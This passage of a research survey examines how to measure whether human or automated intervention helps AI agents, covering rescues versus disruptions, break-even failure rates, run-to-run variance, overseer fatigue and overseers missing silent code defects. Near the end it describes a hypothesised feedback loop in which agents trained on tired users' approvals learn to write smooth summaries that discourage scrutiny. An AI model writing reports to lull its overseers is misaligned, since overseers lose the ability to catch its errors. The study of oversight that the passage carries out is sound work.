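With one intervention per task, the trained trigger scored within five points of a system that got help at every step. A straight line between the scores for no help and constant help gives only about 35% at that level of help. Random timing also scored well above the line, because a single nudge in a long task can free a stuck agent. Measured against the line, the trigger improves the score by 28 points, but its 15-point lead over random timing is a fairer estimate.

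The simple difficulty threshold did worse than random timing. Min and colleagues trace this to flickering, in which the agent reaches a hard spot, gets help for one step, takes back control, drifts into trouble again and asks for more help. The threshold correctly detects hard moments, but it isn't based on how the task will go after the help.

The trained trigger does take account of it. Min and colleagues first recorded practice runs with help at random steps, and used them to estimate how each situation develops with and without help. They then set a price r for each intervention. The trigger requests help only if

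extra chance of success > r × extra interventions expected from now on.

The penalty for asking for help acts as the threshold, and raising it makes the agent ask less. At a high penalty, the agent used 0.4 interventions per task and succeeded in 47.5% of tasks. When interventions were timed at random, it took 1.1 per task to reach the same success rate. The same practice runs can be used for every penalty, so the designer can predict the human's workload at each setting before running a full test.

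Each success rate rests on only 40 tasks, so the 15-point lead over random timing is a difference of six tasks, and the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap (47% to 76% and 33% to 63%). The lead also nearly disappeared when the help the agent could call for was instead a search over several possible next actions, since good timing makes little difference if the help isn't much use at any particular moment. With this kind of help, the trained trigger succeeded in 45% of tasks and random timing in 43%, both with 1.4 interventions.

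A sophisticated trigger can also lower the curve of reward against attention cost. Zhang and colleagues gave three GPT models a gate that estimated how much each answer would reduce uncertainty about the user's needs. Under the same question budgets, the models asked about as often with the gate as without it, but earned 4.6 points less at equal attention cost. A review step with a memory of the user's earlier answers removed many poor questions and cut attention cost by 13%. It made no detectable difference to reward compared with a random mix of budgets at the same cost (+0.2 points, interval −0.4 to +0.8), so the rewards suggest that it moved the agents along the same curve.

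### When large gains seem to come from rare help

*Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a web-browsing agent from Microsoft with features meant to make human involvement effective without demanding much effort. The reported results on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require searching the web and reading documents, look like an extreme case of well-timed help. The agent completed 30.3% of 162 tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task, yet it reportedly asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

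Those figures must be incomplete, because a gain of 21.6 points is more than twice what the earlier bound allows if the user is involved in only 10% of tasks. The agent also asked the simulated user for the final answer in 18% of tasks, which accounts for the difference. The user may therefore have contributed to as many as 28% of tasks, and in many of them the contribution was the answer itself. That is still a large benefit for a modest number of requests, but it depends on a user who already knows what the agent is trying to find out.

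Some of the gain may come from a second model's reasoning rather than human knowledge, as with the helper model in the Minecraft study. A simulated user that ran on a stronger model, without the extra information, reportedly raised success to 42.6%.

A real user would also have to do more than answer requests for help. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes "action guards", which ask the user to approve or reject any step that the agent considers irreversible, such as closing a browser tab. Each approval request interrupts the user as a question does, but a count of requests for help would leave it out.

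## Separating the tasks that help rescues from those it spoils

In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the language model DeepSeek-V3 completed six of 30 research tasks alone and six different ones with a simulated human partner. With the partner, it completed 25% of the 24 tasks it had failed alone, or six tasks. Those six were its only successes with the partner, so it must have failed all six tasks that it had completed alone.

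The net gain can therefore be zero even when the agent solves a completely different set of tasks with help than without it, and positive even when help spoils many tasks. Increasing rescues and reducing disruptions also require different changes. A designer might get more rescues by improving the answers or having the agent ask earlier, and fewer disruptions by interrupting the agent less often or choosing one that copes better with interruptions.

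### The break-even failure rate

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that succeed with help, and d the share of the agent's unaided successes that fail with help. Rescues then make up p × r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p) × d, so the value of oversight is

V = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The earlier equation split this same gap into the share of runs that escalate and the average gain in those runs. In the invented airline trial, the agent working alone fails 40 of 100 bookings. If help rescues 33 of them and spoils three of the other 60, r is 82.5% and d is 5%. The value of oversight is then 0.4 × 0.825 − 0.6 × 0.05, or 33% − 3% = 30 points.

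Setting V to zero and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

p* = d / (r + d).

Help raises success only if the agent fails more often than p* when it works alone. For the airline, p* is 0.05/0.875, or 5.7%. Suppose the airline buys a better agent that fails on only 4% of bookings, and the employee works as well as before, so r and d stay the same. Help would then rescue 3.3% of bookings and spoil 4.8%, lowering success by 1.5 points. In practice r and d would change too, because the remaining failures are probably harder to fix.

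If d is larger than r, p* is above 50%, so help is a net benefit only for an agent that fails more than half its tasks.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

The formula comes from *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model, called the critic, intervenes instead of a person. At each step, the critic estimates how likely the agent is to fail the task. If the estimate exceeds a threshold τ, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or keeps the action and adds a warning. The critic can intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

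The critic predicts failure well. Its AUROC is 0.94, which means that if one picks a random step from a failed run and another from a successful run, the critic gives the step from the failed run the higher risk 94% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on HotPotQA, whose questions each require facts from several documents, on GAIA, and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They tried four versions of the critic, using each of the two kinds of intervention with and without a correction for overconfidence. On GAIA, even the least harmful version cut the agent MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 46.7% to 16.7%. The critic raised success only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without it. The largest gain there was for Qwen-3-8B, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

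The published HotPotQA results are enough to calculate separately the share of tasks the critic rescues and the share it disrupts. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how each agent would perform if the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. Such a critic cannot disrupt anything, so its gain equals the share of tasks rescued. Subtracting the real critic's net effect from that gain gives the share disrupted. The table uses the version that undoes actions and corrects for overconfidence.

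| Agent | Success alone | Success with critic | Tasks rescued | Tasks disrupted | Failure rate alone | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 43% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 30% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 4.0% | 29.5% | 36% | 81% |

The critic spoiled about seven of MiniMax's tasks for each one it rescued. A separate count in the study, pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, lists 61 rescues and 62 disruptions for MiniMax. Those would almost cancel out, but MiniMax's success rate fell by at least 25 points on each benchmark, so it is safer to rely on the success rates.

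In every disrupted run, the interventions interrupted an agent that would have succeeded within its first two steps if left alone. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that means "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Working alone, the agent immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo", but after three interventions it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. With MiniMax, repeated interventions often used up all the available steps, and the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

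Better timing recovered little of the loss. On HotPotQA, Qwen had a 57% success rate alone and 51% with the critic intervening at τ = 0.6. Intervening at random moments, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, and a crude rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%.

Vasudev and colleagues also tested a range of values for the threshold τ with Qwen on HotPotQA. Raising τ relaxes the threshold because the critic then intervenes only when it predicts failure with higher confidence.

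| Threshold τ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% | 57% |

Success peaks at a threshold of 0.7 and then falls, although it might be expected to keep rising towards the 57% baseline as interventions become rarer. At 0.9 it is still nine points below that baseline. If we ignore chance variation, the earlier bound implies that the critic still intervened in at least 9% of runs at this setting.

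The zigzag is weak evidence, because differences of a few points between neighbouring thresholds could easily be luck. The scores are whole numbers, so each setting was probably run once on 100 questions, and τ = 0.6 scored 51% in this sweep but averaged 54.7% over three runs in the main experiment. Luck is a less likely explanation for all six settings falling below the baseline.

### Predicting the effect from a pilot

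Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning interventions on. Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks and Qwen-3-8B. The agent failed 89% of the time alone, and the critic rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate is therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is higher, the critic should help, by about

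0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 10.7% − 6.2% = 4.5 points.

In the full test on 202 tasks, the four versions of the critic raised success by 1.1 to 2.8 points, a smaller gain than the pilot predicted.

The disruption rate in this pilot rests on very few cases, because the agent rarely succeeded and only successful runs can be disrupted. If the pilot ran each task three times, as the main experiments did, the agent succeeded in about 16 of 150 runs and the critic spoiled nine of those. The 95% Wilson interval for nine out of 16 is 33% to 77%, which puts the break-even rate anywhere from 73% to 87% even if r is exactly 12%. When an agent rarely fails, a pilot has too few failures to give a good estimate of the rescue rate. A tester should therefore size a pilot by how many successes and failures it will contain, not just by how many tasks.

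### What carries over to human help

The formula only counts outcomes, so it applies equally to a human, but the rates may differ. The critic's standard warning contains no new facts, only a statement that the action may lead to failure and a request to reconsider. A traveller who mentions that they want economy class gives the agent information it could not have worked out alone, so r should be higher with a human wherever missing information causes the failures. The critic also interrupts without being asked, whereas an agent that escalates stops itself. However, an approval request from a separate guard program can interrupt the agent much as the critic does.

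The agent's reaction to an interruption is more likely to carry over to human help. An agent that abandons a correct answer when an automated message casts doubt on it may do the same when a person writes the message. More detailed feedback doesn't reliably help either. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation tailored to the situation, written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Human helpers also make mistakes, especially under a heavy workload.

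### Rescues and disruptions in HAS-Bench

Wu and colleagues' HAS-Bench comes closer to human help, since its simulated users hold information and authority that the agent lacks. It has 397 tasks in six domains and a five-level scale of human involvement:

1. The agent works alone.
2. The agent asks for input only at key points.
3. The human and the agent are equal partners. The human answers questions, comments on drafts and approves risky actions, mostly when the agent asks.
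4. The human takes more initiative and the agent assists.
5. The human drives the work throughout.

The experiments compare levels 1, 3 and 4. At level 4, the simulated user also volunteers a prepared piece of information at a fixed point in the task, whether or not the agent has asked for it. GPT-4.1 played the user in the main experiments, and as the agent it achieved these success rates:

| Domain | Agent alone | Equal partnership | Stronger human initiative |
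|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Wu and colleagues excluded the service domains from this sweep because the customer is part of the task, and they excluded bargaining because it requires another party.

The averages rise at every step, but the step from partnership to stronger initiative rescued 27 tasks and broke 13. In research it rescued eight and broke seven, a net gain of one task out of 30, or 3.3 points. A language model that reviewed the 13 broken tasks attributed seven to information that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input. It never chose the other available option, "unrelated agent failure". That result is doubtful because each task ran only once at each level, and some of the 13 might have failed on a second attempt even without the change in level.

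Wu and colleagues publish the rescue rate for the step from working alone to partnership, but not the disruption rate. As with DeepSeek-V3 above, adding the rescues to the agent's unaided successes and subtracting its successes with the partner gives the disruption rate. The results for GPT-4.1 are as follows.

| Domain | Tasks | Succeed alone | Rescued | Lost | Succeed with partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
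| Coding | 115 | 45 | 24 | 9 | 60 |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 397 | 90 | 73 | 22 | 141 |

Human help adds 51 successes overall, but with it the agent fails about a quarter of the tasks it could do alone. In airline service, help lowers success by 6.5 percentage points, even though the agent fails 84% of the tasks unaided. Help there rescues only 8% of the tasks the agent fails alone and spoils 80% of those it completes alone, so the agent would have to fail more than 91% of tasks unaided for help to raise success.

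Those airline rates come from only six changed outcomes. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur 69% of the time. For research, with 17 rescues and one loss, the equivalent probability is about 1 in 7,000. Both probabilities come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose outcome changed.

Partnership raised the weaker GPT-4.1-mini's coding success by 7.8 points, but that net gain hides the tasks it spoiled. It rescued 29 tasks that the model failed alone and lost 20 of the 42 that the model could do alone.

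The benchmark probably overstates the value of human help because it excludes tasks that an agent could complete just as well alone. Help can add little on such tasks but can still do harm. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Current agents would complete more of these tasks alone, so help could rescue fewer of them and could spoil more. In the service domains, removing the human also removes the customer, so the totals include the value of having a customer to talk to.

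The gain also depends on the simulated user. On a subset of 60 tasks, partnership raised GPT-4.1's success by 11.7 points when GPT-4.1 played the user and by 25.0 points when DeepSeek-V3 did. In coding, changing only the user's manner, for example from a novice who gives little detail to a senior reviewer who gives a lot, changed success by up to 21.8 points.

### How many outcomes change by chance

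When an agent fails a task without help and then succeeds with it, the help may not be the reason. To measure how often outcomes change by chance, the tester can run the autonomous baseline twice and count the "rescues" and "disruptions" between the two runs, which are all due to chance because the setup is the same.

If a task succeeds with probability s in each independent run, the chance that it fails in one run and succeeds in the next is s(1 − s), and the chance of the reverse is the same. A task with even odds flips in each direction a quarter of the time, and a task that always succeeds or always fails never flips. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had a 20% chance of success on each of the 30 research tasks. On average, a second unaided run would then lose 4.8 of the first run's six successes and "rescue" 4.8 of its 24 failures, so the complete turnover at the start of this section could be mostly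 luck.

Vasudev and colleagues report how often at least one of two unaided runs answers a HotPotQA question correctly, which allows a rough version of this check. Subtracting the accuracy of a single run gives the share of questions that a plain rerun would "rescue".

| Agent | "Rescued" by a second unaided run | Rescued by the critic | Disrupted by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 11.0% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
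| GLM-4.7 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11.0% | 4.0% | 29.5% |

For every agent, rerunning the task "rescues" more questions than the critic does. A rerun should also lose about as many questions as it gains, so chance alone could explain the disruptions seen with Qwen and GLM. MiniMax has far more disruptions than that, which must reflect real harm. This comparison is approximate because the critic's runs shared a random seed with the baseline, which may have prevented some outcomes from flipping by chance.

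Fixing the random seed does not prevent all changes in outcome between runs. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, reran a web agent on 224 tasks with a fixed seed and at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. Between 12% and 14% of outcomes still changed, with 4.9% to 7.6% of tasks switching in each direction between success and failure. Some of the variation came from the model host's servers, which process requests in changing batches, and some from websites that changed between runs.

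Wei and colleagues wanted to measure how much it helps to show the agent each page in a different form, such as a screenshot instead of text. Adding the best alternative form raised the share of tasks the agent solved by 2.0 to 7.1 percentage points. Rerunning the agent with the original form raised it by 4.9 to 7.6 points in the cases where they tried it.

Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then searched different parts of the code, and only the second fixed the bug. One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but 52.9% at least once in five runs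 and only 15.5% in all five. It therefore solved more than a third of the tasks in some of the five runs but not in others.

Newer models can be much more consistent between runs, though this depends on the task. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. On the harder video-game tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 62.1% of tasks but in all three on only 34.5%. Simulated users add further variation. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), where models play users with set personalities, repeated runs of two GPT-6 models agreed on 74% to 92% of tasks, and agreed less often in chat than on websites and apps. Testers therefore have to measure how often results change by chance on the specific tasks and models they are testing.

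### Using the control

Suppose the airline reruns its 100 bookings without help and again gets 60 right, but six earlier failures now succeed and six earlier successes now fail. Chance alone then "rescues" 15% of the failures and "disrupts" 10% of the successes. With help, the rates were 82.5% and 5%. The rescue rate is far above chance, while the disruption rate is below it, so the three lost bookings are no evidence that the employee did harm. The employee may even have prevented some failures that would have happened by chance.

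The rerun also shows how much the success rate could change by chance. If F of N outcomes flip between two identical runs, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the difference in success rate has a standard deviation of (√F)/N. For the airline this is (√12)/100, or 3.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain a gain of 5 points but not one of 30.

A test of the net change can't show whether the gains and losses behind it are real. *Change2Task* (2026) compared coding agents on original software tasks and on rebuilt versions meant to be equally hard. Of 2,400 matched pairs, the agents solved 133 only in the original form and 135 only in the rebuilt one. McNemar's test correctly finds no significant difference between these counts. But it would give the same result if a human had truly rescued 135 tasks and ruined 133 others. Only a rerun of the baseline could distinguish the two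 situations.

To identify the tasks that help spoils, the tester needs to run each task several times with and without help. If a booking succeeds in nine of ten runs alone but only two of ten with help, the disruption is real, whereas a drop from six to five probably isn't a real disruption. Detecting small average effects also takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a two-point difference on their 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs of the whole set for each system, and a one-point difference takes 36.

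*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses fewer runs. It runs each baseline three times to measure how much the results vary, then judges most modified agents on a single run against that variation. This assumes that the modification doesn't change how much results vary between runs. Human help may well violate that assumption, because an answer that raises the chance of success on a task from 50% to nearly 100% also makes the results vary less.

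### Splitting a run in two

Another way to reduce chance flips is to let the assisted and unassisted runs share everything up to the moment of intervention. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this with an agent in ALFWorld that sometimes received outdated information about its surroundings. They copied the run at a chosen point. One copy continued, while in the other the software checked the surroundings again and gave the agent the current state, which they call a refresh.

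Across 106 tasks, refreshing an agent whose information was outdated rescued 17 tasks and spoiled ten, raising success by 6.6 points. Refreshing an agent whose information was already correct rescued two and spoiled six, lowering success by 3.8 points. The 95% intervals for both changes include zero.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a rule on these paired results to predict whether a refresh would change the outcome, not only whether something had gone wrong. In 300 new runs, it produced 11 rescues and two disruptions. A detector that triggered about as often but looked only for faulty information produced six rescues and no disruptions. The first rule's net advantage of one percentage point could be due to chance. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such experiments, recommends this kind of comparison, which varies the timing of the intervention but not its content,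 and counts both rescues and disruptions.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, keeping the timing and changing the content. In a further test with outdated information, the software checked the surroundings but hid the result from the agent. This rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh had rescued, so most of the rescues did not depend on the new information. A tester could apply the same control to human help by having the person send a polite reply that contains no information. If the agent recovers just as often, the recoveries come from the interruption rather than the person's knowledge.

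## Repeating the measurement with real people as overseers

People tire when an agent asks too often, and they lose practice and context when it rarely asks. A threshold sweep changes how often the agent asks, so with human overseers it also changes the quality of the answers, and therefore how much each escalation helps. The quality of a simulated user's answers doesn't depend on how often the agent asks.

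### The same agent with simulated and real partners

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. The agents worked alone or with a partner who could send messages and edit the shared work. In one set of tests, GPT-4o played the partner and had hidden information about each task. In another, 99 people took part in 150 sessions and compared the joint result with what an autonomous agent produced from the same request.

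The simulated tests had a limit of 30 steps, and an agent that didn't finish in time delivered nothing. Shao and colleagues scored only delivered work. The table instead counts undelivered work as zero, by multiplying the delivery rate by the average score. It covers the one agent they tested with both kinds of partner, which also ran on GPT-4o.

| Task | Delivered alone | Delivered with simulated partner | Score alone | Score with simulated partner | Delivered with real partner | Real partners who preferred the joint result |
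|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 87% | 74% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 100% | 86% |
| Related work | 96% | 97% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 100% | 66% |
| Data analysis | 99% | 89% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 100% | 74% |

Help from real partners improves the result on all three tasks, but help from the simulated partner slightly lowers the score on two of them. Much of the difference comes from how often the work gets finished. Agents with a simulated partner often ignored its messages or repeated themselves until they ran out of steps, whereas real people made sure the work got done. Real people also spent 21% to 32% of their actions working on the task directly, which a simulated user that only answers questions can't do.

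The two comparisons use different measures, and the second probably favours collaboration. People may prefer a travel plan because they helped to write it, and the autonomous agent had only their opening request to work from. The agents also date from 2024. Still, a tester who relied on the simulated partner could have been wrong about whether oversight helps or hurts.

Shao and colleagues sorted the agents' mistakes into 26 types, and the types that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real ones too (a rank correlation of 0.80). Simulated users may therefore be good enough for finding an agent's faults, even where they give a poor estimate of how much a person would add.

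### When requests are many

Each of those sessions involved a single task, so they can't show what happens to a person who answers requests all day. Turan models this for a guard that screens a coding agent's actions. The test set has 125 actions that Turan labelled by hand, 83 of them dangerous enough to need a human decision. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

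r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, and bottoms out at 20% after 65.

When the guard's threshold is relaxed, the guard approves more dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the rest. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the guard escalates 64% of actions at the best threshold, and 42% of dangerous actions get through, compared with 57% if it escalates everything. With a capacity of 50, it escalates 72% at the best threshold, and 22% of dangerous actions get through, compared with 39% at full escalation. A simulated user who never tired would catch every dangerous action at full escalation, so a sweep with one would have made the strictest threshold look best.

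This result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, which is severe and doesn't come from measurements on people.

A better source for the shape of fatigue is Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their method, FALCON, decides whether a person or an AI system should classify each image in a series, and takes into account how many images the person has already handled. They base its fatigue curve on research in psychology. Accuracy w first rises as the person warms up, from w₀ to a peak, over the first pL of L cases. After that it declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

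w(n) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + exp[k(n − mL)]),

where n is the number of cases the person has handled, mL is the point of steepest decline and k sets how sudden the decline is. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% by the fifth case, falls to 85% by about the 38th and 73% by the 60th, and then levels off near 70%.

The experts in FALCON's experiments are simulated too, and they don't recover from fatigue within a session. But its designers also used one curve from real radiologists. In data that Cowley and Gale published in 1997, the radiologists' correct recall rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings.

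Suppose a reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action fell in the same way, at a steady rate. Over 100 reviews, the reviewer would miss about 28% of the dangerous actions, only six points more than the 22% missed by a reviewer who didn't tire. Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 44%, all because of fatigue. With the milder decline, escalating everything would do far less harm and could even be the safest policy. Only measurements of the people who will do the reviewing can show which decline applies.

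Existing measures of human load don't capture this either. The attention cost in *Ask Less, Ask Better* is the same for the hundredth question of the day as for the first.

### Checking without finding the error

People also miss errors when they aren't tired. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

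In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
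|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test run | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Obtained evidence that would expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways. The most common failure was checking the work without testing for the defect. In 23 tasks, people only reran an existing example or made some other generic check, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

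Participants rarely knew they had missed a defect. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent on the task was a much better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Evaluators may therefore learn more from recording how long overseers take than from asking them how well they are doing.

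Detection in ordinary work could be lower than 39%, because the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks and participants saw their results halfway through. It could also be higher, since at least one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to check carefully. Participants had no warning of the silent defects, whereas an escalation is itself a warning. They readily spotted faults that came with a visible failure, so an agent that stops and says it is stuck probably gets similar attention. People probably pay less attention to a guard that requests approval for hundreds of routine commands, because they learn that a request seldom means trouble.

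Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

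The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In the final study, each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one. The published averages make it possible to work out the counts behind these figures:

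| Judgment | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people would otherwise have rejected. The display helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they were wrong. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it does show why a test of overseers should count missed errors and false alarms separately.

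Overseers can also help before an error happens. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight arrangements. The arrangement had a more reliable effect on how often agents took problematic actions than on whether people corrected those actions. Agents took fewer problematic actions under arrangements built around a plan, but people's ability to intervene did not improve as much.

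Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. A threshold sweep counts only the agent's questions, so it can miss much of this effort. Relaxing the threshold may also shift human work from answering questions to checking results, so the number of questions would fall faster than the total human workload.

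*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results for website designs that manipulate users, such as hidden terms and loaded default options. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when supervising an agent. But supervising also took more mental effort and narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the tricks.

### When requests are rare

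Relaxing the threshold relieves overseers' fatigue, but it may also leave them less able to help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that overseers need. Overseers lose practice because the agent does the work, and when it seldom needs help, they also stop following what it is doing. When the agent does ask for help, the case is likely to be rare and difficult, and to require the skill and context that the overseer has lost. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

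Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

The evidence they cite supports parts of the argument to different degrees:

- Research on automation since the 1980s supports the claim that people who only monitor a system are worse at taking over from it. This is the best-established part, though most of that work predates agents based on language models.
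- A 2025 study at several medical centres found signs that endoscopists lost skill after they began using AI in colonoscopies. This is close to the outcome that matters, but the study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The doctors were also using an AI aid during their own procedures, which is different from answering an agent's occasional requests.
- A 2025 experiment recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The participants were writers rather than overseers, and brain connectivity doesn't show how many errors a person would catch.
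- Interviews and personal accounts describe developers who feel distant from the code they review. They help explain how skill might fade, but they can't show how common the problem is or how large.

None of this evidence compares people who receive many requests with similar people who receive few. It makes it plausible that people lose skill near full autonomy, but it doesn't show how rare requests have to be before the loss begins or how long the loss takes.

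In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success is enough to make people less attentive, a long run of successes between escalations could make them much less so. But the second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

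Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan as an agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The coding study gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They checked about as often in both rounds, but in the second they chose better checks and read the evidence more accurately. People can apparently improve quickly when they find out what they missed, though in ordinary work they often don't find out.

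A plot of average success would hardly show a loss of skill among overseers when the agent is almost fully autonomous. If only 1% of runs escalate, an overseer who has forgotten everything can lower average success by at most one percentage point compared with a perfect one. Those few runs may still include the most serious mistakes, so a tester has to measure directly how well people handle the escalated cases.

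Loss of skill would also make the curve depend on the order in which the thresholds are tested. With a simulated user, a threshold gives the same expected result regardless of which settings came before it. But an employee who has spent six months with an almost autonomous agent may handle a stricter threshold worse than one who has worked with that threshold all along. A company that relaxes the threshold may therefore be unable to recover its old success rate just by moving it back.

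### A sweep with human overseers

To capture these effects, a tester can randomly assign people to different thresholds and hold each group's rate of requests constant until its performance settles. Everyone should take the same test of unaided skill before and after. If one person moved quickly through all the thresholds, as a simulated user does in a sweep, fatigue from one would carry over into the next and skill would have no time to fade. Fatigue can appear within a session of 100 cases, but loss of skill may take months, and the studies of agent oversight described here were far too short to detect it. Nobody has established how long such an experiment must run, so the tester should plot performance weekly and continue until it stops changing.

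The tester also needs to know the right answers to some requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them. Airport security similarly uses threat image projection, which tests baggage screeners with artificial threats in X-ray images. At the invented airline, the software could occasionally submit a booking for the wrong date and block it from taking effect if the employee approves it. Correct bookings in the same stream would show how often employees reject good work.

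The planted errors should have undisputed answers. When Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions while playing three reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. The errors should also be equally difficult at every threshold. In the coding study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, a difference large enough to hide any effect of the threshold.

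This kind of test takes many requests when few of them contain planted errors. If one request in 20 contains a planted error, a tester who wants 60 planted errors at each threshold needs about 1,200 requests per threshold.

| Requests per reviewer per day | Planted errors per reviewer per day | Reviewer-days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 600 |

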